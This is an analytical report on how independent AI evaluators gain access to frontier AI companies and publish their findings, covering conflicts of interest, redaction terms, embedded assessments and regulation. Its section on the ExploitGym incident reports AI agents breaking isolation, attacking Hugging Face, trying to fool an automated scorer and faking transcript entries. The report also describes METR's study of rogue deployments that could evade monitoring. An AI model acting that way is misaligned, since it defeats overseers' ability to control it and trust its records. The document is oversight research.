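The people who know most about testing advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them. Tom Cunningham, an economist whom METR hired in 2025, had most recently been a data scientist at OpenAI. Former employees know how a company makes decisions and which records to ask for. But they may have friends there, and an evaluator who hopes to join a company may not want to embarrass it.

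Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and outside evaluators, in either direction. They would still let recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit that someone else leads, because there are so few experts. But a cooling-off period does little about shared beliefs. Even with no financial ties left, evaluators and developers who learned their trade in the same teams may overlook the same dangers, much as Kent's analysts and Kennedy's advisers did over Cuba.

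Former employees may also own shares they can't easily sell, because many AI companies are still private. If an evaluator holds shares worth $2 million and her report lowers the company's value by 1%, she loses $20,000. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Apollo's stricter rule bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. This is safer, but it excludes some of the people best able to do the work.

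### AEF-1 and assurance levels

AEF-1, a standard published in 2025 by the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators must have enough technical access to test what they claim to have tested, their pay must not depend on the results, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. NPR reports that several evaluators have adopted the standard voluntarily. METR's staff helped write it, so the evaluators have partly set their own rules.

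SecureBio's disclosure about Astra followed the AEF-1 standard, so readers know how little time SecureBio had. But the standard did not give SecureBio more time. Evaluators can insist on its conditions only by turning down work, and a company can then approach a less strict evaluator.

Brundage and colleagues propose going further, with four levels of assurance that tell readers how far to rely on an audit.

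| Level | Typical access | What auditors could still miss | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal documents | Deliberate concealment; gaps between policy and practice | Disclosure of conflicts |
| 2 (moderate) | Months; some model internals, decision records, wider interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Cooling-off periods, several sources of income, disclosed contract terms |
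| 3 (high) | Years; full model internals, any relevant staff | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Payment from someone other than the company |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Probably government involvement |

They recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models among the first level 1 audits.

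The independence rules are lightest at level 1, where auditors have to take most of what the company tells them on trust. The rule that someone other than the company must pay the auditor applies only at levels that nobody can yet carry out. An auditor's ties to the company matter as much at level 1 as at level 3 when she notices a problem and has to decide whether to report it. Strict rules about her income would not, however, help her find a problem that the company could conceal from a level 1 auditor anyway.

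Spreading income across clients is also difficult in such a small industry. Rules in other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator paid equally by all its clients would need at least seven to keep each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold, unless evaluators also find clients other than the leading developers.

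Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, which would gain business if companies adopted its proposals. These contributors also know the practical problems better than most outsiders, and some of the rules they propose would restrict their own employers.

### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so neither depends on donations or fees from companies. But they too rely on companies for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary.

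The British institute got unusually deep access under its agreement. From May 2025 OpenAI let it test prototype safeguards against biological misuse, use models with certain guardrails removed and read the reasoning of the models that monitor users. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The American centre found an attack that worked about half the time and could take control of computer systems that one of OpenAI's products could access. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

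Fixes like these are good evidence that close cooperation can make products safer, although OpenAI's post is a company's account of a partnership it was proud of. Close cooperation can also give the evaluator a stake in the result. The AI Security Institute says its work with developers is meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help the companies strengthen their systems. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the collaboration. That may well be true, but the institute was partly judging its own work.

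The British institute is publicly funded, but it has not always had more time with a model than other evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that it and Apollo each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A government can threaten to make access compulsory if AI companies refuse it, which a nonprofit can't do. But the staff of a government institute answer to ministers, who may want those companies to invest in the country or may have praised the technology in public. Even staff who have nothing to fear from a company may therefore know which findings would be unwelcome to their own government.

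## What happened when evaluators worked inside AI companies?

In 2026 several AI companies let outside evaluators see far more than a model that was about to go on sale. METR took part in five such exercises, two of them with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR took no payment for any of them, in line with the policy in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Because METR was involved each time, differences in what the public learned probably come mostly from the terms of each exercise and what there was to find. But the five cases can't show how a tougher or more timid evaluator would have behaved.

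| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI pilot | Employee-level access at Anthropic | Research speed at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 16 February–16 March | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | 21 July–11 August | Announced 15 October | 12 August–29 October |
| Staff | METR team, four companies | Two from METR, one from Redwood | One from METR, one from Redwood | Six from METR | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people |
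| Access | Best internal models, their reasoning, company information | Agents' messages, about 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | Offices, hardware, internal tools | Internal research data, about 15 interviews |
| Payment to METR | None | None; about $400,000 in free credits | None | None | None; free tokens |
| Company's redaction right | Any non-public information | Any non-public information except broad scope and terms | Sensitive information | Limited categories | Any non-public information |
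| Right to disclose redactions | Yes; METR noted only highly relevant ones | Yes, mostly in agreed wording | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Withheld from the public | Some supporting details | All but 30 raw excerpts of reasoning, some figures, details of one model | All but a broad summary | No report by 20 November | Most of the key evidence |

### Four companies at once

For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and explained how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very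 hard to detect or stop.

An evaluator who could only test released products would have struggled to reach that conclusion, because it depended on how well each company monitored its own agents.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. But no company had the right to approve the public report as a whole, although some of METR's earlier agreements had required such approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response.

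The terms also allowed omissions that readers could not see. Because a company could withdraw without public notice, outsiders cannot rule out that a fifth took part and left. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies removed several details that supported the main claims, and the text does not mark these removals. Readers lost little if METR judged relevance well, but they cannot check whether it did.

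### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then went to OpenAI's offices to find out what the agents had done and why. Both organizations published the findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

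Hugging Face could study the break-in on its own servers, but OpenAI had the record of what the agents were thinking. That record revealed motives and behaviour that a log of network traffic would barely have shown. The investigators concluded from it that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so they could fool it, and cared less about stealing the answers. The agents knew the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others. Some also experimented with faking entries in their own transcripts, and the investigators found traces of this in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

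OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. The investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They received a fuller set of 1,196 only on the last visit. That set came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

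The way OpenAI chose the first set could have misled them badly. Suppose a search for signs of intrusion found 40% of the 700 attackers but only 1% of the 500 agents that used the board and stayed out of the attack. The search would return 280 attackers and five others. Someone who took this for a fair sample would think 98% of the agents had joined the attack, when the true share was 58%.

The extra time also let the investigators correct simpler mistakes. They had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually belonged to an agent that had organised much of the cheating. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the report would have been less detailed and wrong in places. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but it could have chosen not to.

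Some limits on the investigators stayed in place throughout. They could ask OpenAI for more data but could not retrieve it from the company's systems on their own. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, though OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. They had also agreed with OpenAI to answer only seven questions, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. The inquiry also left out agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training, which had been going on since May.

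Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair and the answer useful. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the investigators found that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. But the answer also attributes part of the behaviour to the test, while the questions most likely to embarrass OpenAI remained out of scope.

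The investigators depended on OpenAI for the analysis too. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too long for three people to read in six days, so agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators warned that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They checked what they could by hand, but its reports alone were more than a thousand pages long.

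The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They also revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to their redaction statement, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

METR also disclosed in a footnote that its investigators knew their report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They said this affected their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. An evaluator can have this worry even if she never expects to return to the same company, because a harsh report may also discourage its competitors from inviting evaluators in.

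Suppose a blunter report would teach the public a tenth more about this incident, but make each of the next three companies that have an incident 10 percentage points less likely to invite investigators. The public would gain a tenth of an inquiry now and lose, on average, three-tenths of one later, so restraint seems to inform the public better. Schlesinger could have defended his silence over the Bay of Pigs in much the same way, and the same objection applies, because whoever investigates the next incident can use the same reasoning to justify holding back again.

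### A report mainly for OpenAI

METR and Redwood were already at OpenAI when the Hugging Face inquiry began. On 21 July each had sent one researcher to try out embedded evaluation, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA reported that the researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on weaknesses in its internal systems. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Both evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

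A good reason to keep such a report private is that attackers could use its list of security weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. The public therefore has only the company's word on what it probably cares about most, which is whether those weaknesses have been fixed.

Stopping evaluators from saying that a redaction took place is harder to justify. If a company removes something important from one summary in five and evaluators aren't allowed to say which one, readers have to be equally suspicious of all five, when they could otherwise have relied on four.

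The pilot was close to the private advice Kent had in mind, and OpenAI learned a lot from it and acted on what it learned. The terms also fit Adams and Ferreira's model, in which a chief executive tells a board more when the board is less likely to use the information against him. OpenAI opened its code to researchers who could publish very little about it. The fit may be a coincidence, since a company might restrict publication about its own security anyway.

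### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR more time than OpenAI had and a broader question, which was how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and did about as much work as two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

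METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. By this measure, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

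Part of the evidence came from models that nobody outside Anthropic could test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had already published an estimate with its Haiku 5.5 model that progress was 1.7 times the old pace, and METR attributed its own higher figure to the newer models. The difference is small, because a year brings about 20 months of progress by Anthropic's estimate and 23 by METR's. Anthropic's estimate is also well inside METR's interval.

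Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models matter more than this suggests. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He writes that with released models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Claude Mythos and then carried on at the old pace. In his view, the newer models rule that out. The distinction is important because a faster pace is much better evidence about next year's progress than a single jump. But three more models are not many, and the estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

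METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. More time inside Anthropic would not have solved either problem.

Inside access helped most in explaining why models were getting better faster. Outsiders can see the acceleration, but they can't easily tell whether a company is making better use of AI in its research or just using more computing power. METR saw the internal figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and the effects of the different causes simply add together, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

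In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

METR had been just as sceptical from a distance. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, among other things. METR could see that the argument was weak by reading the report, but it needed internal data to make a better estimate of its own.

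Working inside also made METR rely on the people it was assessing. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the best informed at the company on the subject, met its staff often, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, later said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. As with Kennedy's advisers and Kent's analysts over Cuba, that agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two sides had used separate data. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The assessment evidently changed their minds, but it is hard to know how much of that was due to the data and how much to their contact with Anthropic's researchers.

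Anthropic held back a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and some topics were avoided in the interviews. METR found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would slow progress in the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about such obstacles several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident in that finding. The Hugging Face investigators had a similar experience, and in both cases an evaluator who had stopped earlier would have published something different.

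### The early warning threshold

METR also used its access to check what Anthropic had told the public. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In a risk report published in August, the company said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read the private version of the report. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

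The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of this kind. Anthropic had a reason to put its best guess below two, because it suspected an overestimate. But the public version left out how close the figure was to two and that the company thought the true value might be above it. Readers could therefore get the wrong idea even if every statement in the public report was true.

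In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. It also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the Hugging Face investigators, went further in her own comments and wrote that the models seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

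Of the five exercises, this one gives the best evidence that an evaluator can work closely with a company and still contradict it in public. A New York Fed supervisor had seen bank examiners captured within three weeks, and METR had been at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Anthropic could have tried to use its redaction right to hide the contrast between its two reports, because one of them was not public, but enough of the contrast appeared in print for readers to see the disagreement.

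### Most of the evidence removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the detailed description of what METR had seen. METR could disclose the removals and how far its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

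The public still can't check the reasoning. METR wrote that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. This uncertainty makes the redactions a greater loss, because other experts need to see evidence that can be read in different ways. If the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, a competent evaluator's summary might have been nearly as good as the evidence itself.

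McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give away commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

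The safety argument for the redactions is serious. If METR is right that research methods matter more than extra computing power here, competitors could copy them fairly cheaply. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the same redactions, and an outsider who hasn't seen the evidence can't tell which passages were dangerous and which were only commercially valuable. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them to get a report at all. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants legislators to read the full version.

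Anthropic was preparing to go public later in November, in what could be the largest stock market flotation ever. The news that its models were improving twice as fast was awkward because its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down, but investors may well have liked it. Anthropic's decision to let METR publish the main estimate is therefore weak evidence that it would let an evaluator publish something really damaging. Its acceptance of the criticism about the threshold is somewhat better evidence.

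### Access without prior approval

On 15 October, while METR's assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that gave METR wider access and Anthropic less power to redact. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA reported that METR would be able to publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic could redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built.

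These terms should help with two of the problems in the earlier exercises. Staff who can search internal systems themselves depend less on a company's choice of transcripts, and staff who stay for months have time to discover their misunderstandings. But they will also have more time to make friends and adopt the company's assumptions. Readers can't watch for that, so the staff's employer will have to, as with the resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

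It is less certain that the public will see more evidence. In November Anthropic said it had removed information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a much broader category than customer data or legal advice. Some of that information might count as details of how models are built, but staff surveys and measurements of research productivity would be harder to classify that way. If METR had written its November report under the October terms, it might have been able to publish much more, or the two sides might have spent weeks arguing about what the categories covered. METR's list of risk assessments on 20 November included none from the new arrangement.

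## Who decides what AI evaluators may see and publish?

METR's terms differed from one exercise to the next because no rule fixed them. In September 2026 two chief executives promised evaluators better terms. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should slow down so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to follow (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*), report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company would take it too, according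 to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The pledges also covered publication. Reuters reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Such independence is hard to combine with employee-like access, because it gives evaluators a freedom to publish that employees don't have. A company lets employees read its code and internal messages because they have agreed to keep them secret, and it can dismiss them if they don't.

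### The evaluators' conditions

Evaluators set out their own terms on 18 September in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). By October, more than 200 people had signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

The signatories want evaluators to have full control over their reports and no other significant business with the company. They also want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Companies should not sue or otherwise retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, and her funding should be secure enough to survive such a report.

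Under the letter's terms, a company would embed several evaluators and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff. The evaluators could speak directly to the board and publish their evidence as well as their conclusions. The company could ask for redactions only within a set time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

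These exceptions still leave a company a lot of discretion. Under the letter, Anthropic could defend its cuts to METR's November report as protecting its intellectual property, public safety or both.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the AI policy research organisation GovAI published three days after the letter, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A fixed schedule would make it harder for a company to delay bad news, since readers would notice a missing report.

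OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they include time for the company to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. This is hard to object to if the finding would help an attacker. But OpenAI also wanted companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing starts, which may give a company more power than any right to edit. For example, the Hugging Face investigators stood by all their conclusions, but they had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

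### Accenture's two roles

In mid-September Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for the work and also has a joint business group with Accenture, under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the open letter objects to this kind of tie.

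Anthropic said it was paying because the work was important and urgent. In a blog post quoted by CNBC (2026), it acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". When NPR asked Accenture about its other business with Anthropic, Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention the potential conflict. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, "so independence and transparency are critical". He is right, but his statement doesn't explain how Faculty will stay independent of a company that its parent also does business with.

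Accenture has many other clients, which should help to keep it honest, according to DeAngelo's theory. But Arthur Andersen also had many clients and still approved Enron's accounts.

### The argument over publication

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry their secrets to rivals. One of these people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

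The fear is reasonable, because few people can do this work and several companies want them. But both measures would make evaluation worse. Staff will say less to an evaluator if a colleague is listening. And if the ban applied to whole organisations, an evaluator could work with only one AI company at a time and would depend on it much more. A ban on individuals would do less harm.

By 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one person. Anthropic told Reuters that describing it as seeking significant control did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice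 was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

These replies don't rule out what the two people described. Anthropic objected only that the description did not fit all of its discussions. OpenAI's standard practice did not cover its summer pilot with METR and Redwood, who could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the public summary. But Reuters did not name its sources, and publicity may have helped the side they favoured.

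A company can also influence what an evaluator publishes without having a veto. For METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. This arrangement lets the company argue for softer wording, but the evaluator can refuse it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic explained that it sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Infobae. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. The top tier adds access equivalent to an employee's, and METR was its only member.

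METR may say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information. To reduce the risk of leaks, Anthropic limits the arrangement to a small group at METR under enforceable agreements. This still allows METR to work with other companies.

Anthropic has some reason to supervise evaluators who are new to its systems, because they may misread a test result or publish something dangerous without realising it. But Anthropic could catch most of these mistakes with a right to comment, and it also claims the right to approve.

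The tiers may also affect which evaluators become free to publish. Suppose five blunt evaluators and five lenient ones start in the lowest tier, and Anthropic promotes two of the blunt ones and four of the lenient ones. Two-thirds of the evaluators able to publish without its approval would then be lenient. An evaluator who hopes for promotion also has a reason to be agreeable while she waits. METR's promotion suggests that this need not happen, because METR had publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report and still reached the top tier.

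Infobae does not place Accenture in a tier. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, the firm with the closest business tie to Anthropic will also need Anthropic's approval to publish.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

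In a post reproduced in the Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that others who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

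OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, as well as a breach of trust beyond anything the three described in their open letter. The company said it is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no further details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising their contracts.

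Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that. Both sides mention contact with outside evaluators, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was OpenAI's real reason for firing them. The public evidence cannot settle either point. Mowshowitz says most outside commentators believed the researchers, but many of them were already suspicious of OpenAI because of its past conduct.

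The remaining employees also do not know why OpenAI dismissed Korbak. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If an engineer thinks Korbak may have lost his job for talking to METR, she will probably tell the next evaluator less, even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss him. The evaluator then gets less information even though the evaluator's contract has not changed. The open letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but its five conditions do not mention retaliation against employees who talk to evaluators.

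OpenAI can't let staff share whatever they like with an evaluator, because some of the information may belong to customers or help attackers. Anthropic tried to prevent this kind of dispute by telling staff they could share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, except for a few listed categories.

### OpenAI's four contracts

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Apollo Research, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings.

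| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | One training run; a second assessment still needs agreement on scope |
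| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; approved models, documents and researchers; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs and the internal workings of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Critics replied that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's answer that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often also approve who is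 on the research teams. Mother Jones is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but some of the restrictions it describes appear in the assessors' own announcements.

The rules on talking to staff are particularly restrictive. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The publication rule stops Apollo from publishing rumours. But under both rules OpenAI may learn what its staff are saying, so an employee with a serious complaint about the company is unlikely to take it to Apollo.

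Other terms are better than in the summer pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something an employee said. METR can set its own priorities within the training run.

There is a more serious gap in what the assessments cover. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the contracts but observed that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the first job Amodei had given embedded evaluators. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under an agreement with the White House, without mentioning Altman's pledge, which is much more demanding than the agreement.

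The assessors accepted these terms although some of their leaders had publicly asked for more. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance had all signed the open letter in a personal capacity. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned on 30 September that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the access they need. The assessors may have thought that accepting limited access now would lead to more later. OpenAI has said it intends a second assessment with Transluce, with broader access, in early 2027.

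### Does the law change who holds the power?

Altman's pledge was a public statement, so evaluators had no contract to enforce. A law could give them a right of access, but most rules in force or under discussion in 2026 were weaker.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by President Trump and executives of six technology companies on 29 September, is voluntary and one page long. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord does not specify how they will do so or who will pay. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator and decide what the evaluator may see.

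The European Union's AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers use outside evaluators, according to NPR. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail, such as how long evaluations should last, but companies sign it voluntarily. In practice, a developer still picks the evaluator and negotiates her fee and access.

In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, had proposed such organisations in 2025, as private groups that the government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Soon after Newsom signed the bills, NPR reported that no law required developers to use outside evaluators. So California seems to have started organising the supply of evaluators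 without requiring companies to give them access.

The FRONTIER Act would bring licensed verifiers into federal law. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July, and Fathom helped draft it. CNBC describes Fathom's scheme as a marketplace, which suggests that companies would choose and pay their own verifiers. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that government oversight is needed because evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff".

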